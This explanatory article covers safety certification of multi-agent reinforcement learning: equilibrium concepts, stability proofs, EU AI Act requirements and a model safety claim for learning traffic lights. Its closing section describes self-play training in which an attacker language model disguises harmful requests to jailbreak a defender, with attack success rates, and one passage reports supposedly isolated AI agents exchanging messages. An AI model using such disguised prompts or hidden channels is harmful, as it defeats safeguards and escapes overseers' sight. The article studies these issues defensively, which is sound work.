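# Safety certification of multi-agent reinforcement learning and the role of stable equilibria

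## Learning agents, games and the three meanings of equilibrium

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn from reward at the same time in a shared environment. An agent is a program that acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Typical candidates for MARL are traffic lights, trading programs, radio transmitters and self-driving cars. Safety certification is an assessor's declaration, backed by evidence, that such a system is safe enough for a stated use.

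Each agent's learning changes the problem that the other agents are trying to solve. Testing one agent, or the whole group on one day, therefore gives an assessor little assurance about how the group will behave after another month of learning. If the assessor could prove that learning settles on one known joint behaviour, and returns to it after a disturbance, they would have something definite to examine. Mathematicians call such a behaviour a stable equilibrium. But "equilibrium" has at least three meanings in this field, and a system can be in equilibrium in one sense and not in the others.

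### Four traffic lights as a Markov game

In one example of multi-agent learning, four road junctions form the corners of a rectangle. Each has a traffic light that divides a 60-second cycle between its north–south and east–west roads, and each light learns its own division. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023) simulated a network of this kind in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*.

The standard formal model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name "stochastic game". Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, give it five ingredients, which look like this for the traffic lights:

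- The agents are the four lights.
- A state is a snapshot of the traffic, with the number of cars waiting on each approach and the positions of the moving ones.
- An action is the number of seconds, from 0 to 60, that a light gives to its north–south road in the next cycle.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and all four actions.
- Each light has its own reward function, which is minus the total time that cars spend on the roads leading into its junction.

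Transitions and rewards depend on the actions of all the agents together. For example, a long green light at one junction releases a column of cars that lengthens the queue at the next junction, whichever signal that junction has shown.

A policy is a function that gives, for each state, the probability that an agent takes each action. A joint policy is the list of all the agents' policies. Czechowski and Oliehoek have each light use the same division for a whole two-hour episode, whatever the traffic, so a single number between 0 and 60 describes its policy. The joint policy is then a list of four numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄). A neural network policy would need thousands or millions of numbers instead of one, but the definitions would stay the same.

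### The learning rule

A learning rule, or learning algorithm, is the procedure that turns an agent's present policy and recent experience into its next policy. For a whole group of agents one line covers a great many such rules:

x(t+1) = x(t) + γF(x(t))

The symbol x(t) stands for the joint policy after t updates. Because t counts updates, not seconds, thousands of cars may pass through the traffic network between t and t+1. The learning operator F has one part Fᵢ for each agent i, which gives the direction and strength with which agent i's algorithm changes that agent's own policy. The positive number γ is the learning rate, or step size.

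In gradient learning, Fᵢ is the slope of agent i's expected reward Rᵢ with respect to its own policy, ∂Rᵢ/∂xᵢ. A traffic light can estimate this slope by running an episode with a slightly longer green and comparing the waiting times. It then moves its setting in the direction that reduces waiting. Each light changes only its own setting, but the direction of the change depends on the settings of all four lights.

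### Why single-agent convergence proofs do not carry over

A single learner in an unchanging environment climbs a fixed reward curve. Each sufficiently small gradient step takes it higher, so it can never cycle back to an earlier policy. This argument fails with several learners, because while one light climbs its reward curve, the other three change their green times and the curve moves. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the environment stay the same. The literature calls this non-stationarity or, as Maisonhaute and colleagues note, the "moving target problem".

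*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) describes mathematically how learning with several agents differs from learning with one. A single agent's gradient steps follow the slope of one function. When several agents each follow the slope of their own function, their combined steps generally do not follow the slope of any one function, so they can cycle or even behave chaotically.

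A group of learners may still converge, but the single-agent proofs no longer guarantee it. Independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment, remains the simplest MARL method, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "useful but dangerous". *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) applies it to radio users and acknowledges that independent Q-learning violates the assumption behind those proofs. Learning still tends to converge in such cooperative settings, which the paper attributes to the users' shared reward, since it consistently favours actions that are good for the group. This explanation is plausible, but it applies to cooperative games and would not support a certificate for competing agents. There is also no decoupled learning rule that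 reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, as Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003.

### Nash, learning and physical equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a local Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone by a small amount. A learning equilibrium is a joint policy x* that the learning rule leaves unchanged, so that F(x*) = 0. A physical equilibrium is a resting state of the controlled system under fixed policies, such as a steady voltage in a power grid.

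| | Condition | What decides whether it holds | In the traffic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No agent gains by changing its own policy alone | The reward functions | No light can cut the waiting at its own junction by altering its own green times |
| Learning equilibrium | F(x*) = 0 | The reward functions and the learning algorithms | The next update leaves all four green times as they are |
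| Physical equilibrium | The system's state stays at rest | The physics and the fixed policies | Each queue is as long at the start of every cycle as it was one cycle earlier |

Physical equilibrium is the easiest to distinguish from the other two. If twelve cars arrive at a junction in each cycle and the green light lets ten through, the queue grows by two cars per cycle for as long as that demand lasts, even if the four green times have reached a learning equilibrium and no longer change. Queues can also hold steady for hours while learning updates gradually move the green times towards a setting that will make the queues grow.

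The kind of Nash equilibrium affects what a proof establishes. In a strict Nash equilibrium, any agent that changes its policy alone does worse. In a mixed one, at least one agent chooses between actions at random. A mixed equilibrium cannot be strict. An agent that randomises between two actions at equilibrium must get the same expected reward from both, since otherwise it would drop the worse one, so it can shift its probabilities between them without loss.

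An ε-Nash equilibrium relaxes the condition by allowing each agent to gain at most ε from changing its own policy alone. For the traffic lights, ε would be measured in vehicle-seconds of waiting.

Agents that keep exploring need a different concept again. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each agent picks better actions more often, but not always. If r(a) is the reward that action a earns against the other agents' policies, the agent plays a with probability

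exp(r(a)/T) / Σ exp(r(b)/T),

where the sum runs over all its actions b and T is the exploration rate. Take an agent with two actions that earn 1 and 0. At T = 1 it picks the better action 73% of the time, at T = 0.1 practically always, and at T = 10 only 52% of the time. As T falls to zero the condition becomes that of a Nash equilibrium.

QRE matters because a common type of learner, the Q-learning agent, comes to rest there. The agent keeps a running score for each action and chooses between actions by the formula above, with the scores in place of the rewards. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte et al., 2024) studies the continuous-time version of this rule, whose interior resting points are exactly the QREs of the game. The learning equilibrium of such agents is therefore usually not a Nash equilibrium, but the paper proves that every QRE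 is an ε-Nash equilibrium and gives a formula for ε in terms of T and the action probabilities. For the agent with rewards 1 and 0 at T = 1, the formula gives ε = 0.27, which equals the expected reward the agent loses by taking the worse action 27% of the time.

### A stable learning equilibrium that is not Nash

Exploration can make a learning equilibrium differ slightly from a Nash equilibrium, but gradient learning can make the difference much larger. Three terms from dynamical systems theory help explain how. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if the process, after a small push away from it, stays nearby and eventually returns. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the process reaches it. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl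 with friction. Finding such a function proves that the process converges to the equilibrium.

Mazumdar and colleagues constructed a whole family of two-agent games with a stable learning equilibrium that is not Nash. One member of the family has these rewards, where each agent chooses any real number:

R₁ = −(3/2)x₁² − 4x₁x₂

R₂ = (1/2)x₂² + 2x₁x₂

The slopes F₁ = −3x₁ − 4x₂ and F₂ = 2x₁ + x₂ are both zero only at (0, 0), so that point is the only learning equilibrium. It is not even a local Nash equilibrium. With x₁ held at 0, agent 2 earns (1/2)x₂², which is lowest at x₂ = 0, so agent 2 could earn more by moving in either direction.

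An eigenvalue test determines whether learning that starts near such a point converges to it or moves away. Near an equilibrium, a small deviation y changes at each update approximately by the rule y(t+1) = (I + γJ)y(t), where I is the identity matrix, γ is the learning rate and J is the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of F. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which agent i's learning direction changes with agent j's policy. The deviation dies out if every eigenvalue of I + γJ has absolute value below 1. For a small enough learning rate, this is equivalent to every eigenvalue of J having a negative real part. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler test for two variables throughout: the trace of J (the sum of its diagonal) must be negative and its determinant positive.

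In the example, J has the rows (−3, −4) and (2, 1). The trace is −3 + 1 = −2 and the determinant is (−3)(1) − (−4)(2) = 5. The eigenvalues solve λ² + 2λ + 5 = 0, which gives λ = −1 ± 2i. The real part is −1, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The nonzero imaginary part means the agents spiral in toward the equilibrium.

Suppose the agents start at (0, 1) with γ = 0.1. Agent 2 follows the slope of its reward up to 1.1 and then 1.13. Agent 1 reacts by moving to −0.4 and then −0.72, which reverses that slope, so from the third update on, agent 2 earns more by moving back down. Agent 2 never reaches the region far from zero where it could do better, because agent 1's reaction changes the reward before agent 2 gets there.

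The quantity V = (x₁ + x₂)² + x₂² is a Lyapunov function for this process. At γ = 0.1 it falls by exactly 15% at every update (here from 2 to 1.7 to 1.445) from any starting point, so the basin of attraction is the whole plane. Distance from the equilibrium is not a Lyapunov function, because it rises from 1 to about 1.34 over the first two updates. An observer who watched only those updates would conclude that the agents were diverging.

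The result also depends on how fast the agents learn. The absolute value of 1 + γλ stays below 1 only for γ below 0.4, and at γ = 0.5 the same agents in the same game spiral outwards. If agent 2 learns more than three times as fast as agent 1, the trace turns positive and the equilibrium is unstable at every step size. Chasnov and colleagues prove that when two agents each adjust one number, every stable equilibrium that is not Nash becomes unstable at some ratio of learning rates, while a stable Nash equilibrium remains stable at every ratio, provided the steps are small. The guarantee for Nash equilibria no longer holds when agents have more than one number to adjust, as any neural network does.

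Conversely, a strict Nash equilibrium can be unstable under gradient learning. For example, two agents might share the reward −(1/2)x₁² − 2x₁x₂ − (1/2)x₂². At (0, 0), either agent would lose by moving alone, so the point is a strict Nash equilibrium. But J has eigenvalues −3 and 1, and the positive eigenvalue drives learning away from the equilibrium along the line x₂ = −x₁, where both agents' rewards increase. Learning converges to the equilibrium only if it starts exactly on the line x₁ = x₂. Mazumdar and colleagues show that gradient learners with random starting points avoid all such saddle equilibria with probability one.

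Curvature makes these mismatches possible. When agents adjust the probabilities of two actions directly, each agent's expected reward is a straight line in its own probability. If the slope is zero, an agent cannot gain by changing its own probability. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) concludes that in two-agent, two-action games any point to which gradient learning converges is a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee no longer holds when a nonlinear function, such as a neural network, converts the numbers an agent adjusts into the probabilities it plays. Where that function is flat, the slope is zero whatever the game's rewards are. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) constructs games in which learning from a random starting point has a nonzero chance of converging to such a flat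 spot.

### Matching pennies and learning that cycles

Learning may never come to rest, even when every resting point is a Nash equilibrium. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two agents each show one side of a coin. Agent 1 wins a point from agent 2 if the sides match and loses a point to agent 2 if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 show heads. Agent 1's expected reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and agent 2's is the negative of that. The only Nash equilibrium is the mixed one at p = q = ½.

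Under gradient learning F₁ = 4q − 2 and F₂ = 2 − 4p. If agent 2 shows heads more than half the time, agent 1 raises p to match it. Once p exceeds ½, agent 2 lowers q to avoid a match. When q falls below ½, agent 1 lowers p, and once p is also below ½, agent 2 raises q and the cycle repeats. The Jacobian has the rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0), with eigenvalues ±4i. Their real part is zero, so the eigenvalue test cannot settle stability in general, but these dynamics are linear and can be solved exactly. Singh and colleagues find that in the limit of very small steps the pair (p, q) moves forever on a circle around the equilibrium, which neither attracts nor repels it.

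With a fixed step size γ, the circle becomes an outward spiral. For the simplest game of this type, *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows that each simultaneous update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + γ². The slopes in matching pennies are four times as steep, so the factor is 1 + 16γ². At γ = 0.01, two agents that start at a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium reach the edge of the square of possible probabilities after about 2,000 updates. Having the agents update in turn stops the outward drift but does not produce convergence. *AltGDA Achieves Global $O(1/T)$ Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) gives examples in which the current strategies of alternating learners do not converge to equilibrium, although their averages over time do.

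Average rewards can also converge when two agents learn simultaneously. Singh and colleagues prove that, with very small or suitably shrinking steps, both agents' average rewards approach those of a Nash equilibrium even while their policies cycle. This guarantee is weak for safety because the agents act on their current policies, not their average ones. For example, a traffic light's green time could average 30 seconds while swinging between 5 and 55.

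Cycling also occurs under learning rules other than the gradient rule. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a broad class of rules in which agents follow their accumulated rewards subject to a penalty. They found that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, whichever penalty each agent uses. Changing the agents' relative learning rates did not stop the cycling in a matching-pennies experiment reported in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019). It only stretched the orbit along the faster agent's axis.

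Exploration helps learning converge. Under the Q-learning dynamics that Hussain and colleagues study, with the same exploration rate T for both agents, the eigenvalues at the centre of matching pennies are −T ± i. The agents cycle at T = 0, but at any positive T the real part is negative and they spiral in to p = q = ½, which is both the QRE and the Nash equilibrium because the game is symmetric in this way. In less symmetric games the two equilibria differ, and exploration also changes the point to which the agents converge.

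## What a safety certificate for learning agents has to state

Certification starts with a written safety claim, specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. An assessor who knows whether learning settles, cycles or spirals outwards still needs this claim to judge whether the four traffic lights are safe, because the learning behaviour does not define "safe". Writing the claim involves six choices, and each one changes the evidence that the assessor should ask for.

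### Which harms count

A safety certificate has to list the harms it covers, because the reward functions do not. For example, the reward for a traffic light that learns to reduce the waiting time of cars does not account for pedestrians. Because the light's actions range from 0 to 60 seconds, it can even give one road the whole cycle while it explores.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, define safety to mean that if the state of the whole system starts inside a set of acceptable states, it never leaves that set. They distinguish safety from liveness, the property that something good eventually happens. "No queue ever reaches back into the next junction" is a safety property, and "every queue eventually clears" is a liveness property. A test can refute the safety property by recording one violation, but no finite test can refute the liveness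 property, because a queue that remains at the end might still clear later.

Convergence of learning is a liveness property in this sense. It concerns where the joint policy ends up, and harm can occur before it gets there. In the earlier example of two agents with a stable equilibrium at (0, 0), the agents moved about a third further away from it before approaching it.

Garg and colleagues also separate local properties, which depend only on one agent's state, from global ones, which depend on the joint state. A minimum green time for each road is local, so each supplier can prove it for its own light. Gridlock is global because it involves the queues at all corners of the rectangle. If every queue reaches back far enough to block the corner behind it, none can move. Each one on its own looks like an ordinary long queue, so evidence about single lights cannot rule out gridlock.

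### An absolute limit or a probability

For each harm, the claim has to say whether it must never happen or may happen with some small probability. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides verification methods in the same way. Formal methods prove that no input from a stated set leads to an unsafe action, while probabilistic methods bound the probability of an unsafe action. In the worst case, the computation needed for a formal proof grows exponentially with the size of the neural network. An absolute limit is therefore easiest to support when a simple mechanism outside the learned part can enforce it, such as a controller that rejects any green time below 20 seconds.

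Marzari and colleagues also distinguish checks of single decisions from checks of whole trajectories. A policy can pass the single-decision check in every state and still fail the trajectory check, because small errors accumulate. A green light that lets through two cars too few is harmless in one cycle, but after 20 cycles it has added 40 cars to the queue.

A failure probability needs a unit, such as per day for one group of traffic lights. A limit of one gridlock in 10,000 days allows a chance of about 10% that a group will gridlock within three years. Across 100 towns, each with its own group, that means about eleven expected gridlocks over the same period. The unit also determines how much testing the limit requires. If n independent trials pass without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that gridlock occurs on fewer than one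 day in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 days without one. That is more than eight years on the street, so most of the days will be simulated, and the certificate will then depend on the simulator as well.

When a certificate makes a claim about the outcome of learning, each complete training run counts as one trial, however many days it contains. It takes 59 runs, all of them clean, to be 95% confident that at least 95% of all runs would be clean.

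### Frozen or continuing learning

A provider can freeze the agents at deployment so that their joint policy no longer changes. The certificate then does not have to cover the learning rule, and the assessor has to examine only one joint policy in its environment. The methods that Marzari and colleagues survey apply to such fixed policies, after training.

If learning continues, the claim has to cover every joint policy that learning might reach. Suppose each light may choose any whole number of seconds from 24 to 36 for its north–south road. Four lights then have 13⁴ = 28,561 joint settings, and testing each for 3,000 simulated days would require about 86 million simulated days. With a proof that learning goes to one known setting and stays near it, an assessor would only have to check that setting, its surroundings and the path towards it. This saving is the main practical reason for assessors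 to care about stable equilibria.

Learning in batches falls between the two. The agents collect experience while their policies stay fixed, and the provider tests each update before releasing it. The evidence for each batch resembles that for frozen agents, but the provider has to produce it again for every release. The provider can also freeze only the agents it controls. If two of the four lights belong to another town and keep learning, the frozen pair still faces a changing environment.

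### Who takes part, and through which channels

A safety claim about a closed group of agents lists the members and their software versions, and tests of that group can support it. If other agents may join, no test can include them all, so the claim has to hold for anything a new agent might do within stated limits, and someone has to check those limits when the agent is admitted. An applicant for a certificate can easily overlook an outside agent. For example, a route-guidance app that learns from congestion and redirects drivers is a learning agent in the traffic network, even though it doesn't control any traffic lights.

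A certificate should list the actual links between agents, not just call the system decentralised or distributed. These links include shared memory, shared training data and physical channels, such as the road that carries a column of cars from one traffic light to the next. Garg and colleagues call a system centralised if one node collects all data and decides for everyone, decentralised if each agent decides from its own data without communicating, and distributed if the agents also exchange information. They warn that the literature has no agreed meaning for the last two terms, and some authors call a system decentralised even when its agents communicate.

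A claim that a channel does not exist also needs evidence, from inspection and from attempts to send something through it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. For channels that do exist, the assessor should ask what happens when messages arrive late, corrupted or not at all.

### Who answers for the joint behaviour

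When one company owns all the agents, it can sign the whole claim. When there are several owners, each can truthfully certify its own agent while nobody certifies the group, so the claim should name one party responsible for the joint behaviour. The evidence for this is mostly contracts that give the named party access to every owner's logs, notice before any owner changes its software, and the power to stop all learning at once. Without that power, the party could detect a dangerous drift but would have to persuade each owner separately to end it.

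### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in road traffic management. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and narrowed the definition of such a component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Software that only shortens waiting times would not meet the first condition but could meet the second, for instance if a bad setting could back traffic up onto a railway crossing.

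Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains the requirement closest to stability. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform "consistently" in these respects throughout its lifecycle. The Act does not define "consistently", but Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a performance measure over time could count as consistency. If learning agents cycle, the result would depend on the averaging period, so a certificate that uses this measure has to state the period.

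The same article requires resilience to errors and faults, including those caused by interaction with other systems. If a system continues to learn in service, the provider must also eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. When several agents learn together, such a loop can pass through the other agents' policies, but Article 15 does not include a test for whether the loop dies out.

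Nolte and colleagues read the article as requiring the assessor to assess each component and derive the performance of the whole from the results. They recognise that components can depend on each other. But when agents learn from one another, most of the difficulty comes from this dependence, and adding up individual results would leave it out.

Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* page, an approved system needs a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification. Changes through continued learning are exempt if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which is explanatory and not binding, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes.

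Documenting the learning algorithm is probably not enough to pre-determine the changes, because the exemption covers changes to the system "and its performance", and an algorithm alone does not fix performance. In the earlier two-agent example, whether the same rule converged depended on the step size. A documented range of joint policies, with an argument that learning stays inside it, would fit the exemption much better. The provider of one light also cannot pre-determine what its neighbour's light will learn, so it can only show that its own claim holds for everything the neighbour may do.

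None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. One reason given in the recitals is that technical standards were late. High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in use before 2 December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus also amended Article 43. Its recitals describe changes to paragraph 3, but an applicant who relies on paragraph 4 should still cite the consolidated text.

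For most Annex III uses, including road traffic, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A city that buys learning traffic lights and wants an independent certificate has to ask for one in its contract. Under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, providers should monitor their systems after deployment and, where relevant, analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems.

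### Standards and safety-case methods

So far, aviation standards explicitly exclude learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, leaves reinforcement learning for later, and assumes that the model is frozen at approval. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE drafted the first issue of their joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for models trained offline. An applicant with reinforcement-learning agents would probably have to agree on a special approval route with the authority.

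ISO published two relevant documents in 2024. ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to argue for the safety of AI in road vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. Neither gives a convergence test for groups of learning agents.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, guides developers through such an argument for a machine-learning component, from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. It assumes supervised learning from a data set that an assessor can inspect. In reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour produces the data, so Imrie and colleagues adapted the method in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). They demonstrate their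 iterative version, AMLAS-RL, on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. With several learners, each agent's data also depend on what the others have learned, so a safety case would need an additional argument about how the agents interact.

### "Multi-Agent Stability" in the Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is the document that addresses interaction most directly, but it has no legal force. It was published in July 2026 with more than 100 contributors and includes a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. "Multi-Agent Stability", the sixth of the report's ten principles, means resilience against failures that arise from the interaction of agents and not from a fault in any one of them, such as coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades.

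Under the principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information, and work out in advance how errors could spread, accumulate, or strike many agents at once through a shared component. Deployers should keep to the developers' constraints and test the agents together, even if each has passed its own evaluation. Developers and deployers share responsibility for system-wide safety controls and for tests across deployments that use the same models, tools or infrastructure. According to the report, one obstacle to joint testing is that companies may be unwilling to expose proprietary agents to each other.

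The principle contains no equation or threshold, and its "stability" differs from asymptotic stability. A traffic network that returned to gridlock after every disturbance would be asymptotically stable but fail the principle, while lights that cycled forever within harmless limits could satisfy it. To make the principle testable, an applicant has to name a disturbance, a quantity and a bound, for example that if one light fails for ten minutes, no queue at the other three exceeds 30 cars. Some of the practices the report collects are easier to check, such as a fixed cap on the number of agents that may run at once.

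The seventh principle, "Runtime Assurance", covers drift after approval. Casper and Mindermann define it as assurance that an agent in operation still has the properties established in its validation. They add that the monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on its reports. If the agent keeps learning, the written claim stays in use after approval, because the monitor needs limits to check against.

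### A model claim for the four traffic lights

The following claim combines the six choices. Its numbers are illustrative and assume that a green light lets through one car every two seconds.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System and conditions | Lights A to D, software version 3.2, each dividing a 60-second cycle between two roads. Each approach receives at most 10 cars per cycle on average. | Version records; traffic counts |
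| Harms | (1) A road gets less than 20 seconds of green in a cycle. (2) A queue reaches back into the next junction. | Hazard analysis of the whole network, including pedestrians |
| Limits | Harm 1 never happens. Harm 2 happens on at most one day in 1,000. | For harm 1, proof that the signal controller refuses settings outside 20 to 40 seconds. For harm 2, simulation across all permitted settings |
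| Learning | Each light updates its setting once a night. All settings, including exploratory ones, stay between 24 and 36 seconds. | A proof or bound for the joint learning process; an independent monitor |
| Agents | Only these four learn. The claim lapses if another light or an adaptive route-guidance service joins. | Inventory of learning systems; yearly review |
| Channels | Each light reads only its own road sensors. The lights affect each other only through traffic. | Network inspection; attempts to pass messages |
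| Responsibility | The city's traffic department answers for all four lights and can return them to fixed 30-second settings within one cycle. | Contracts with suppliers; a shutdown drill |
| Validity | Twelve months, or until any line above ceases to hold. | Monitoring log |

Only the line on learning needs a theory of how the four lights learn together. Engineers can support the other lines by inspection, contract, measurement or simulation. The learning line matters because the signal controller's own limits are too loose to prevent harm 2. A road with 20 seconds of green clears exactly the 10 cars that may arrive in an average cycle, so a few busy cycles could leave a queue that never shrinks. With 24 seconds it clears 12, which leaves some room to recover.

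## How a stable equilibrium could support a safety claim

The learning line in the traffic-light claim keeps every setting between 24 and 36 seconds, which leaves 28,561 joint settings to examine. Suppose the supplier could prove the stronger claim that the four lights learn to give 30 seconds each and then stay within one second of that. Each light would have three possible settings, and the group would have 3⁴ = 81 joint settings. Testing each joint setting for 3,000 simulated days would take 243,000 days instead of about 86 million.

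### The argument in four premises

The argument behind this saving has four premises:

- The model premise: the game in the proof matches the real system in its agents, actions, rewards, transitions and learning rules.
- The convergence premise: from the starting policies in use, learning reaches the equilibrium.
- The safety premise: the group behaves safely at the equilibrium and at every joint policy near it.
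- The recovery premise: after a disturbance of a stated size, the joint policy stays near the equilibrium and returns to it.

If all four premises hold, further learning cannot lead the agents to unsafe behavior once they reach the equilibrium. Harm could still occur before then. The supplier can shorten that period by training the lights in simulation and switching them on at the equilibrium, but the simulator must then be accurate enough to find the right equilibrium. An error in the model also undermines the other three premises, because any proof of them is a proof about the model.

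The safety and recovery premises also need compatible bounds. Safety tests establish a radius r around the equilibrium within which behaviour is acceptable. The stability proof then has to give a distance d such that a disturbance smaller than d never moves the joint policy farther than r from the equilibrium.

The earlier two-agent example with the Lyapunov function V = (x₁ + x₂)² + x₂² shows how to calculate d. V lies between 0.38 and 2.62 times the squared distance from the equilibrium. Since V never rises, the distance can never exceed √(2.62/0.38) ≈ 2.6 times its value just after the disturbance. If the assessor has tested everything within a distance of 1, the certificate can cover disturbances of up to 1/2.6 ≈ 0.38. V falls by 15% per update, so it takes 29 updates, or about a month at one update a night, to lose 99% of its value. A second disturbance during that month could add to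 the first.

Assessors will usually have to test the safety premise directly, but in a few kinds of game, a useful property follows from the equilibrium itself.

### Equilibrium policies in two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, whatever one agent gains the other loses. Let V(π₁, π₂) be agent 1's expected reward when the agents use policies π₁ and π₂. At a Nash equilibrium (π₁*, π₂*), agent 2 cannot gain by switching, so agent 1 cannot lose by agent 2's switching:

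V(π₁*, π₂) ≥ V(π₁*, π₂*) for every policy π₂.

The right-hand side is the value of the game. Agent 1's equilibrium policy therefore averages at least this value against any opponent, whether or not that opponent learns, plays well or was present during training. In matching pennies, an agent that shows heads half the time averages 0 points per round against any opponent. An agent that shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 points per round to an opponent who always shows tails.

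An ε-Nash equilibrium gives an approximate guarantee. Agent 1's reward is at most ε below the game's value, and a new opponent can lower it by at most another ε, so agent 1 gets at least the value minus 2ε against any opponent.

A certificate with this guarantee would not have to list the possible opponents. But the guarantee requires exactly two sides with directly opposed rewards, and the four traffic lights do not meet that condition. If one light leaves its equilibrium setting, its neighbour's equilibrium setting may become a bad one.

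### Attacker and defender language models

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the zero-sum argument to chatbots. An attacker writes a prompt and a defender responds. A reward model, a program that scores responses, gives the defender −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The attacker receives the negative of that score. The paper's theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

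The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender at equilibrium gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium reward could be no higher than −1. But a defender that refuses every request earns at least 0. The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusal, which contradicts the assumption that the pair was at equilibrium.

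The proof assumes that refusal is always safe and never earns less than 0. "Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so the theorem does not cover harms that the reward model misses.

The argument also assumes, less obviously, that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. Language models usually sample their responses at random, in which case the argument bounds only the average score. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt for which the best possible response is a refusal, which scores 0. On some other prompt, the defender could give a dangerous answer half the time and a perfect one half the time, which also averages 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, so this too is an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues ran their safety benchmarks with random sampling turned off. A certificate that relied on the theorem would have to require that it also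 be turned off in deployment.

According to the appendix, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training converges to one. To show that a trained pair is at equilibrium, an assessor would have to show that no prompt would earn the attacker a higher reward, which is practically the safety claim. The theorem therefore saves work only if a separate proof establishes convergence.

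In the experiment, a single language model played both roles under different instructions. The training set contained 26,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign. The attacker rewrote some of them, for instance by disguising a harmful request, and the defender answered. Each role could reason privately before writing. The WildGuard classifier judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender had refused. The defender lost points for refusing benign prompts, since otherwise it could score well by refusing everything.

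Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and stopped after 200 training steps. For the three Qwen2.5 models, the percentages of attacks that succeeded before and after training were:

| Attack | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful prompts (WildJailbreak) | 86.6 → 53.9 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 74.2 → 37.2 |
| One prompt, refined repeatedly (PAIR) | 29.7 → 14.8 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 21.8 → 10.8 |
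| Conversation over several turns (X-Teaming) | 88 → 62 | 88 → 80 | 76 → 66 |

Natasha Jaques, one of the senior authors, said in a 2025 talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, that harmful outputs fell by up to 95%. That figure is close to the best case. On plain harmful prompts from one benchmark, a Llama model's rate of harmful responses fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. For the four models that started with ordinary safety training, the average relative improvement across benchmarks was 33% to 45%.

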